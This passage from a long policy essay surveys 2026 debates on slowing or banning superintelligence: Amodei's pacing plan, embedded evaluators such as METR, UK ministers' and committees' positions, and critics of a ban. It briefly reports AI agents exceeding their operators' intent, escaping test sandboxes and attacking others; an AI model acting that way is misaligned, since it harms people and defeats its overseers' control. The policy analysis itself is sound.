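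Amodei is more specific than Hinton about what a delay would achieve. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Current models can do these things, and researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes that even an extra year or two, used to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

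The comparison with bacteria can also be used against Amodei. If researchers learned little about the models of 2026 by studying those of 2023, they may learn little about a superintelligence by studying today's models. Amodei could answer that researchers would keep learning from each new model, which is why he wants to slow development instead of halting it. That works only if the last model before the dangerous one is similar enough to it for those lessons to apply.

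He also weighs the harm of waiting. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who believes that has a strong reason to prefer a short delay to an indefinite one.

### Evaluators inside the company

The first of Amodei's three steps is for each leading company to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step immediately and called on governments to require it of the other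 companies.

Anthropic has since started to do what it promised. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialists will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of funding them.

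On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. METR sent six people. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their conclusions. However, it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

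On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to tell readers this and to describe much of what was missing. Anthropic explained that the information could "accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible reason for a company that wants the field to slow down, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take METR's word for its conclusions.

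In his newsletter post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Gyges would apply the stricter rules for accountants, under which he thinks METR would probably have to withdraw. He objects more to the arrangement than to the people, whose candour he praises. A law that gave evaluators a right of entry would stop Anthropic from revoking their access, but would not address the social ties.

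### Agreed limits on speed

In the second step, leading companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast capabilities advance. Evaluators could check whether each company keeps to those limits. Wood reports that Amodei conceded this would need government support, including antitrust waivers. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, since such agreements usually harm customers. Felstead (2026) had already warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that competition law might prevent a coordinated pause. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that European companies would have nobody to ask for a waiver.

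The limit would also need a unit, and compute and test scores have the same weaknesses here as in a legal definition of superintelligence.

The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's. ABC News describes three levels of agreement, from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. They could also limit how fast AI improves itself. Amodei compares this last option to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. The comparison is imperfect because a country with fewer missiles than its rival can still deter an attack, whereas nobody knows how much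 advantage a small lead in self-improving AI would give.

### What Altman, Musk and others agreed to

Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. He also wrote that the subject had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his post.

On 14 September, Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman*. The company now writes a safety case, a documented argument that a project is safe enough to go ahead, before any training run it expects to "significantly increase capability". Its older rules dealt mainly with the release of finished models. The change matters if Hinton is right that the danger begins when a company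 first runs a model. Altman said the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

Altman did not need an exemption because he was describing steps a company can take alone. That reason does not extend to an agreement with Anthropic on how fast both companies may advance. He also did not commit OpenAI to any particular limit.

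Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, wrote "Dario is right". CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) presents this as agreement with Amodei's assessment. Musk also repeated his view that highly capable AI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons, Gibson reports. He attached no conditions to his support in those posts, but he didn't promise any action by xAI.

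*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed the idea. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay. Donald Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China and, on 14 September, called the premise a "sick conspiracy", as quoted in *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026).

By mid-October, Trump's government supported the first step, outside inspection, but the president still publicly opposed the slowdown that inspection was meant to verify. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

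### From promises to legislation

In November Amodei asked for more of this to become law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a bill based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. According to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he would let American states pass stricter laws and would not let companies escape liability for harm by showing that they had obeyed the rules.

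On automated AI research, this brings him fairly close to Casar and the Sobel bill. Amodei had already written in September that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". A strict speed limit might stop mostly the same experiments as a loosely drafted ban.

He still rejects a general halt, writing that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

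### How a slowdown differs from a ban

Wood reports that Hinton called Amodei's warning sensible but repeated that it would be foolish to build systems more intelligent than people before anyone knows how to control them. Amodei expects developers to learn much of how to control such systems while building them. Both men can support a slower pace next year and still disagree about what should happen when a company is ready to train a superintelligence.

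At that point, the two proposals would put the burden of proof on different people. Under the 2025 Statement, the company would have to wait for a scientific consensus and public support. Under Amodei's slowdown, it could go ahead after taking "adequate time" over safety and having evaluators confirm this. If the evaluators were unsure, the Statement would still require the company to wait. Under Amodei's plan, the result would depend on how legislators wrote the rules, and the company decides until they write them.

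Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 Statement, thinks Amodei asserts the most important point without arguing for it. In his December response, he says Amodei has to believe that good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, since otherwise Anthropic's strategy would make no sense. That strategy is to lead the field and so encourage other companies to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that leading also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate". He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. The two men disagree about whether the same approach will work on much more capable systems, and neither can settle that by pointing to current models.

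### Whether companies can be trusted to slow down

Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that when Amodei wrote the first essay, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, so he doesn't want the competitors to police themselves. In his newsletter post about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". OpenAI, by contrast, said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic's sale went ahead on 19 November, and the Associated Press called it the biggest ever.

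None of this shows that Amodei is insincere. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) allows that the proposal may be sincere but observes that a slower pace would also suit the leading companies' strategy. The agreed limits could protect whoever was ahead when they took effect. Anthropic also now has public shareholders, who may be less patient than its founders if slowing down reduces its profits.

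Karpf's best point is that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR has no such power. Supporters of a ban can use the same argument, since a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Amodei's November proposals answer some of this criticism by asking for legislation, but the commitments remain voluntary until Congress acts.

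### If rivals keep going

Amodei replies to supporters of a ban that refusing to build the technology may simply put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". If careful developers obeyed a ban and others ignored it, the least careful would build superintelligence first. He wants to keep American export controls on AI technology for the same reason, so that democracies are far enough ahead to take time for safety.

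A slowdown faces the same difficulty, as a simple calculation (not Amodei's) shows. Suppose American companies are *g* months ahead and slow to a fraction *s* of their former speed, while their rivals continue at that speed. The rivals catch up after

*g* / (1 − *s*) months

If the Americans have a six-month lead and no agreement with their rivals, they gain six months before the rivals catch up, whether they slow down or stop completely. At half speed, they have 12 months to do six months' work. At three-quarters speed, they have 24 months to do 18 months' work. To get the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, they would need a lead at least that long or an agreement with the rivals.

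The danger from rivals is a weaker reason to prefer a slowdown to a ban than it first appears. Both policies provide the same amount of time until rivals catch up, though a slowdown also lets researchers study better models during that time. The larger difference comes afterwards, when companies that had agreed to slow down could speed up again, while companies under a permanent ban in one country would have to wait for legislators to change the law as rivals overtook them. ControlAI answers that the ban should be international.

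## The British government's case for narrower rules

The British government rejected Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it. Ministers said a ban wasn't the "right approach", though Figueiredo reports that they were "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security. By the end of November the prime minister was describing the danger in terms close to Hinton's, but he did not propose a ban.

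### The government's reasons

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had explained the policy to Parliament a day earlier in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). It covers a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended, and doesn't mention the bill or superintelligence. The Commons science committee had raised one of these incidents, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, in a letter to him on 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

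Narayan wrote that every incident happened during testing or development. His main argument is that existing good practice with thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" them. If he is right, the government needs to get organisations to take those precautions, and has less reason to outlaw a kind of AI that doesn't exist. But he also wrote that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. Both claims can be true if the people running the agents took too little care, which would be a reason to regulate AI developers as well as hospitals and power companies.

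Most of the money in the statement is for defensive measures. The government has committed £115 million to AI biosecurity and a team to respond to incidents involving agents, £210 million to cyber security for public services and £90 million to cyber security for the wider economy. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to manage threats, including those from AI. None of these measures would require a company to show that a new model is safe.

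Growth is another reason for narrower rules. Narayan wants Britain to be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from" the most advanced AI. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee later used OECD estimates to suggest that AI could add up to £38 billion to output each year, making the economy up to £400 billion larger after a decade. The bottom of the range is less than a third of that. These estimates are for AI in general, and a ban on superintelligence would not affect most of it. Growth is a stronger argument against the Sobel bill's rules on precursors, which could keep British companies from building their next models.

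The government also prefers to regulate AI where people use it. In a written answer in April, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said this was right for "the vast majority of AI systems". The medicines regulator, for example, checks software that reads scans, and the financial regulator checks software that approves loans. This approach suits a general-purpose technology, because one model can do both jobs and each has different dangers, but it doesn't suit a system that might escape while its developer is still testing it.

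A week after Narayan's statement, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers chaired by Sobel, criticised the results of this approach. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the law "patchy and confused" and complained that it "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems". The committee was mainly worried about discrimination, privacy and redress, but a law that doesn't reach developers won't prevent loss of control either. Narayan's answer to this sort of criticism, given to a committee and recorded in a UK Parliament transcript, is that the AI Security Institute studies models before deployment and shares its knowledge with regulators such as Ofcom, which oversees the media.

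In May an MP asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough, given warnings that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026) records his answer. He first cited the rules that apply at the point of use, then a new power to bring chatbots under the law on illegal content, but neither would hinder a company building superintelligence.

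The government has also cited uncertainty about when superintelligence might arrive. In a Lords debate in January, its spokesperson said there was "considerable debate around the timelines" and mentioned up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). But in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan said that "we cross the threshold into the age of super intelligence". He may have meant it loosely, but the minister's words make it harder for the government to argue that it is too early to legislate.

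In the same speech he said that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island". Neither a British ban nor narrower British rules would stop a company in California, so his point is a better argument for an international agreement than for one kind of domestic law over another.

Narayan began the speech with the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament then created an inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan argued that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical specialists, but it has no right to enter AI companies equivalent to the inspectors' right, under an Act of Parliament, to enter the mills. Narayan promised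 to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not commit there to a law on superintelligence. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the new pledges went far enough.

### The bill's passage through Parliament

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure for MPs who are not ministers. The MP has ten minutes to argue for a new law, an opponent may reply for the same length of time, and the House decides whether to allow the bill to be introduced. MPs who allow this do not necessarily support the bill. The bill then waits for one of the Fridays reserved for private members' bills, usually behind bills whose sponsors won priority in a ballot. Debate stops at 2.30 pm. After that, one MP can block any bill still waiting by shouting "Object".

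A bill that starts this way has little chance of passing if the government opposes it, but it can attract attention and force ministers to state a position. Sobel seems to have had this in mind when he wrote in PoliticsHome that his bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers and came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others. They asked Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement through "a coalition of the willing" while Britain chairs the G20. The government still said the bill was not the right approach. It has since taken up part of the request for an international agreement, but the agreement it wants is about keeping control of AI and does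 not include a prohibition.

Ministers became more careful about ruling out options. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which, taken literally, includes a ban. He also denied sending his cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation the previous week, and enclosed an article he had written for The Times.

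The bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November, but it is unclear whether MPs reached it that day. They very probably did not approve it, because a vote for a ban would have been a major defeat for the government. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out the government's plans on 30 November without mentioning the bill.

### What the business committee recommends

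Byrne's committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later the committee, whose 11 members come from three parties, published *Guardrails for growth*. The report identifies ten gaps in British law and makes recommendations on each.

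The committee starts from the fact that Britain has no legislation on the safety of frontier models. The AI Security Institute isn't a regulator. It relies on companies' cooperation to test models, and has no guarantee of seeing one before release or hearing about an incident. If it thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, no law settles the matter. In January a parliamentarian asked what ministers could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that might help people make chemical or nuclear weapons, and Narayan answered in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ten months later the committee still listed the lack of powers to halt deployment as a gap.

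Four of the ten gaps are closest to what Hinton asks for when he compares AI with medicines. To fill them, the committee wants a legal power to obtain access to models, safety evidence before release, compulsory reporting of incidents and a power to stop a dangerous system. It also wants independent checks of companies' safety claims, stronger protection for whistleblowers and rules on what companies do with a model before they release it.

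These would be only part of a larger system. The committee also suggests that the government may need a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. It says each has limitations on its own and asks ministers for a strategy explaining how they would work together.

### Which of the rules would restrain a developer of superintelligence

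Most of the proposed rules would help the government find out that a company was close to building a superintelligence. Fewer would stop it.

| Proposed rule | What it could do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal access to models | Let officials discover dangerous abilities | The company could carry on unless officials had another power |
| Safety evidence before release | Keep an unsafe system off the market | The company could still build it and use it privately |
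| Compulsory incident reports | Warn officials and other developers | The report would come after the failure |
| Power to halt deployment | Take a known system out of use | It might not cover training, or might come too late |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Restrict the work before release | The effect would depend on how strict the controls were |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Delay or prevent publication of a model's files | The company would keep its own copy |
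| Limits on acceptable risk | Define when a project is too dangerous | Officials would need a way to enforce them |

A company in London could train a system far more capable than any on the market and, instead of selling it, use it to design the next one. A rule requiring evidence before release would not apply, because the company would not be releasing anything. Officials with a right of access might find the system and conclude that nobody could control its successor, but they would need a further power to stop the work. A power limited to deployment might not be enough, unless the law counted a company's private use of its own system as deployment.

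Controls on training and internal use could stop this company. Combined with a strict limit on acceptable risk, they could amount to a conditional ban, as could an approval system like the one for medicines. Parliament would then be giving officials the power to refuse a project, whereas an outright ban would refuse all such projects in advance. This would allow more flexibility, but it would also give companies more opportunity to pressure officials.

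Liability would help less. The prospect of paying compensation makes companies careful about accidents they can afford, but it is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that would destroy both the company and the courts. Protection for whistleblowers could be more useful, since an employee may be the first person outside management to know what a secret project can do.

### Burnham's four principles

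On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He brought a letter from the AI Security Institute, which was highly uncertain but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

Burnham said humans must remain in control of AI and offered four principles to start an international discussion. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how well developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should do good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

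Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report. They closely match it on incident reporting and independent checks, but Burnham was vaguer about the power to stop a system that goes wrong. He did not specify whether the government or the developer would intervene, or what would happen if they disagreed. Byrne asked whether the companies would cooperate, given that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in METR's recent assessment. Burnham answered that people in the industry had told him "that intervention is needed".

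The government's practical commitments were more modest. Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier models and improving cyber defences. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them optional help from the institute. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, under which organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or risk tougher fines. But the bill mainly covers organisations that might be attacked, so it would not obviously require a developer to report that its own agent had broken into somebody else's network.

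### Managing the danger or preventing it

Campaigners for a ban object that rules like the committee's would manage a danger that the government should prevent. ControlAI's draft of the Sobel bill lists the "effective prevention" of superintelligence in Britain as its first purpose. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that the government has interpreted AI safety as the "prevention and mitigation of harms". Mitigation is sensible for fraud or a cyberattack, but not for extinction. If Hinton is right that there would be no second chance, incident reports and a power to stop might both come too late.

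During a Lords debate on 29 January, a supporter of international action cited Mary Warnock's committee on fertility treatment as a precedent for acting early, crediting Baroness Harding with the example (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, although no one could yet keep an embryo alive that long. The rule became an international standard. It shows that a country can set a limit before the science reaches it, but a 14-day limit is much easier to check than a limit on superintelligence.

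The reply to the campaigners is that narrower rules can be enacted and enforced now, because the models already exist and so does an institute whose staff know how to test them. A court could easily decide whether a company had refused access or failed to report an incident, which are simpler questions than the Sobel bill's definition of superintelligence would raise. Access and reporting rules would also help to enforce a later ban, because officials can't stop a project they don't know about.

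Many of the campaign's supporters have long wanted such rules. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argued for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, with the AI Security Institute as the regulator. Someone who holds that view can support both the committee's recommendations and the Sobel bill. The danger for the campaigners is that ministers might pass only the easiest rules, such as incident reporting, and leave companies' private work on superintelligence unregulated.

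The government's own record weakens its reply more than anything the campaigners have said. Ministers could enact narrower rules now, but those rules won't restrain anyone until they become law. By 30 November ministers had announced principles, spending and a cabinet committee, but no bill that would let officials examine a frontier model or stop its development.

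## The case against a ban

British ministers rejected a ban but accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous. Some of Hinton's best-known opponents think the danger is imaginary. Jensen Huang of Nvidia puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Other critics are as worried about superintelligence as Hinton is, but expect a ban to make things worse.

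### Huang's attack on Hinton's predictions

On 23 September 2026 Ezra Klein, who hosts a New York Times podcast, asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of disaster. Huang replied, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), he also said that doomers had a "horrible" track record and called forecasts like Hinton's hurtful because they could scare young people away from college.

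Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October with his comparison to a bus that might crash. He added that people had once treated rogue agents communicating with one another as fiction, and that it had "all happened" since, as Constantin reports.

Hinton and Huang largely agree that estimates of the risk are unreliable. Hinton called them a wild guess in August, and the 1% in the headline of Alpañés' interview, published a week after the Guardian's, lends some support to Huang's low opinion of them. But Huang's 0% is a much bolder forecast with no more research behind it, and he can't know the risk is zero if nobody can calculate it.

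The word "all" is also wrong. Hinton's longest-held prediction, that neural networks would work, came true, and Nvidia now makes most of its money from chips that run them.

Huang was referring to Hinton's prediction about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Ifeng's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026) reports Hinton as saying that AI would completely replace them within five years and that medical schools should stop admitting students. Hinton's actual statement, at a conference in Toronto in 2016, was a little milder. He said people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

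Hinton was wrong about radiologists' jobs. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Huang agrees with him on that point. He told Klein that AI now analyses scans better than people do, and that hospitals need more radiologists because they can treat more patients.

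Wallstreetcn's *黄仁勋发声* (2026) reports that Huang had listed other failed forecasts at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September. Only the one about radiologists was Hinton's.

| Forecast, as Huang gave it | Where it came from | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will replace radiologists within five years | Hinton in 2016, in milder words | Wrong about jobs, much better about reading scans |
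| AI will write 90% of code within 6 to 12 months | Probably Amodei in March 2025, who said three to six months | Too early, though AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies |
| Half of entry-level jobs will disappear within 6 to 9 months | Probably Amodei in May 2025, who said one to five years and meant office jobs | Undecided until 2030 |
| GPT-2, a language model, is too dangerous to release | OpenAI in 2019 | OpenAI released it within nine months, having seen no strong evidence of misuse |

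None of these forecasts was about losing control of AI, but they are still some evidence about the people who made them. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, had already used Hinton's mistake about one job, radiology, to question his wider warnings. The best version of that argument is that Hinton judged correctly what a program could learn to do but overlooked everything else a radiologist does. He may be making a similar mistake when he infers that an AI more intelligent than people would be able to take over, because a takeover would also require money, equipment and a great deal of luck.

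This is a reason to distrust Hinton's numbers and dates, but a poor reason to think the danger is negligible. He has also underestimated AI progress, once expecting machines to take up to 50 years to outsmart people. Counting past false alarms can't settle the matter either, because nobody would be alive to count a warning of human extinction that came true.

### Whether ordinary engineering is enough

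Huang's more constructive argument is that safety is an engineering problem. He told Klein that AI is software that pursues an objective somebody gave it, and that developers can isolate it, test it and decline to sell it. He said Nvidia devotes 80% of its research and development effort to checking its designs, while AI companies devote about 80% to making models more capable and 20% to safety. He wants them to reverse those proportions, according to Wallstreetcn.

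He is also stricter than his reputation suggests. Huxiu reports him saying that a laboratory that can't control its own AI must close. He objects to companies demanding an exemption from competition law before they will slow down, and says they should stop on their own if they believe they have lost control.

Hinton would probably agree with most of this, but not with the timing of the tests. At the All-In Summit, Huang said that a company may do recursive self-improvement internally as long as it tests the product before releasing it. By Hinton's reasoning, the danger begins when the company first runs the system, so a test before release could come too late. Huang also leaves it to the company to decide whether it has lost control, and a company in a close race has a strong incentive to decide that it hasn't.

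LeCun made a similar case in Seoul on 12 October. With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, according to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026). Max Tegmark uses aircraft to argue for the opposite policy. *SHOULD WE BAN ARTIFICIAL SUPERINTELLIGENCE?*, an unsigned account of a debate, describes him comparing superintelligence with aircraft, medicines, nuclear reactors and restaurants, all of which must meet safety standards before customers can use them. LeCun assumes that developers could meet such standards, whereas Tegmark wants them to show it first. If LeCun is right, developers should be able to show it, and the conditional ban in the 2025 Statement would not last long.

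Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blames the summer's rogue agents on leaks in sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where companies test AI. Leaks explain how the agents got out, but not why they attacked anyone afterwards.

### Too remote, or too vague

LeCun opposes slowing down because he thinks AI improves gradually, in many fields at different speeds, so an all-powerful system can't suddenly appear. He said in Seoul that today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and programming, it mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. He thinks a different kind of system is needed, one that understands its surroundings and predicts what will happen next. He is pursuing his own plans at his new company, AMI Labs, so he has a commercial as well as a scientific interest in this view.

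Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, gave a fuller version of the argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, banks and governments are slow to adopt even excellent tools. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a brilliant system has only as much power as people give it, and that people can limit that power in many ways besides making the system's goals perfect. In a 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that would not make it wrong.

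Slow adoption is a good reason to expect jobs to change slowly. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because an AI company can start using its own system immediately, and an agent can break into the computers of people who haven't adopted it.

Mowshowitz pointed out that if superintelligence is far off, the ban in the 2025 Statement would do little harm for years. The two bills' rules on precursors, however, would affect companies immediately.

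The complaint about vagueness has become stronger since September. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An American official could now read "a ban on superintelligence" as a ban on all AI. Hinton told the Guardian that Trump's use of the word showed he understood "almost nothing" about AI. Huang also uses the word broadly, and said at the All-In Summit that a self-driving car is already a superintelligence within its narrow field, with a tenth of the accidents that people have.

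A ban is still possible, because legislators can define their own terms, as the two bills do. But campaigners will have to keep explaining that they aren't trying to ban self-driving cars.

### Medicine, science and growth

The most serious harm of a ban is that people would die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument crudely in 2023, when he wrote that preventing AI that could have saved lives was a form of murder. Nick Bostrom made a much better case in 2026, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will die of something.

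A rough calculation (not Bostrom's) illustrates this. A woman might expect to live another 40 years, or another 1,000 if a safe superintelligence cures ageing. If she cares only about her own life expectancy and must choose between superintelligence now and never, she should accept any risk of death below 96%, because a 4% chance of another 1,000 years gives her an expected 40 years.

Suppose that ten years of safety research would lower the risk of extinction from superintelligence by 5 percentage points. A 40-year-old woman has perhaps a 2% or 3% chance of dying during those ten years, so she should wait. At 80 her chance would be roughly half, and she should not. Opponents of a ban are therefore right that some people would die because of a delay, and that many of them are old or ill now. But the argument assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing, and it ignores people who aren't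 born yet, who would lose everything in an extinction and very little from a delay.

Supporters of a ban answer that most of the benefits don't require superintelligence. The introduction to the 2025 Statement says that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, argued in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the danger comes from combining high intelligence with generality and autonomy. Developers could keep building systems that lack one of these. The usual example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that only predicts the shapes of proteins but has helped biologists all over the world.

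This reply refutes the claim that a ban would end medical progress through AI. It also reduces the number of deaths a delay would cause. The earlier example assumed that a safe superintelligence would prevent 6 million deaths a year. If specialised AI could prevent half of those without superintelligence, a delay would cause 3 million deaths a year, and a fall in risk from 10% to 5% would justify waiting 133 years instead of 66.

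The reply has two other weaknesses. Much of the recent progress in mathematics has come from general-purpose models, which are much harder to separate from the path to superintelligence. Specialised AI might also not stay legal under every bill. Under the Sobel bill, scientists could probably keep using a program that designs proteins, as long as people meaningfully controlled it. But the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid anyone to possess a system that can help to design weapons of mass destruction. A program that designs medicines might also be able to design toxins, so the bill could outlaw the kind of specialised tool that campaigners praise.

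Economic growth is easier to protect than cures. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. They say the slowdown would still involve economic growth "roughly doubling every year". The scenario isn't evidence that this would happen, and it describes a delay with an end date, but it shows that some people who want a long delay also expect rapid growth.

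### Who would gain power

Dean Ball fears that a ban would end with governments building superintelligence under special permission. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related objection to policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they say fewer outsiders can then study the technology or build defences against it, and one failure at a licensed developer could affect everybody. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks and accidents, whoever causes them.

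Their objection applies more to licensing than to a ban, because under a ban nobody would hold a licence. The Sobel bill would also bind the British state. But officials would still gain a great deal of power over computing and research, and someone would eventually have to decide whether to lift the ban.

Supporters of a ban have a weaker answer to the objection that some people would ignore the law. If a secret project succeeded while everyone else obeyed, its owners would have no rivals with comparable systems to resist them. Supporters have to rely on catching such a project early.

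Supporters of a ban have a good reply to the general charge that it would concentrate power, which is that racing would too. Trump's slogan on the subject is "whoever wins AI wins". If he is right, a race would give one country, and perhaps one company, power over all the others.

### The White House and the race with China

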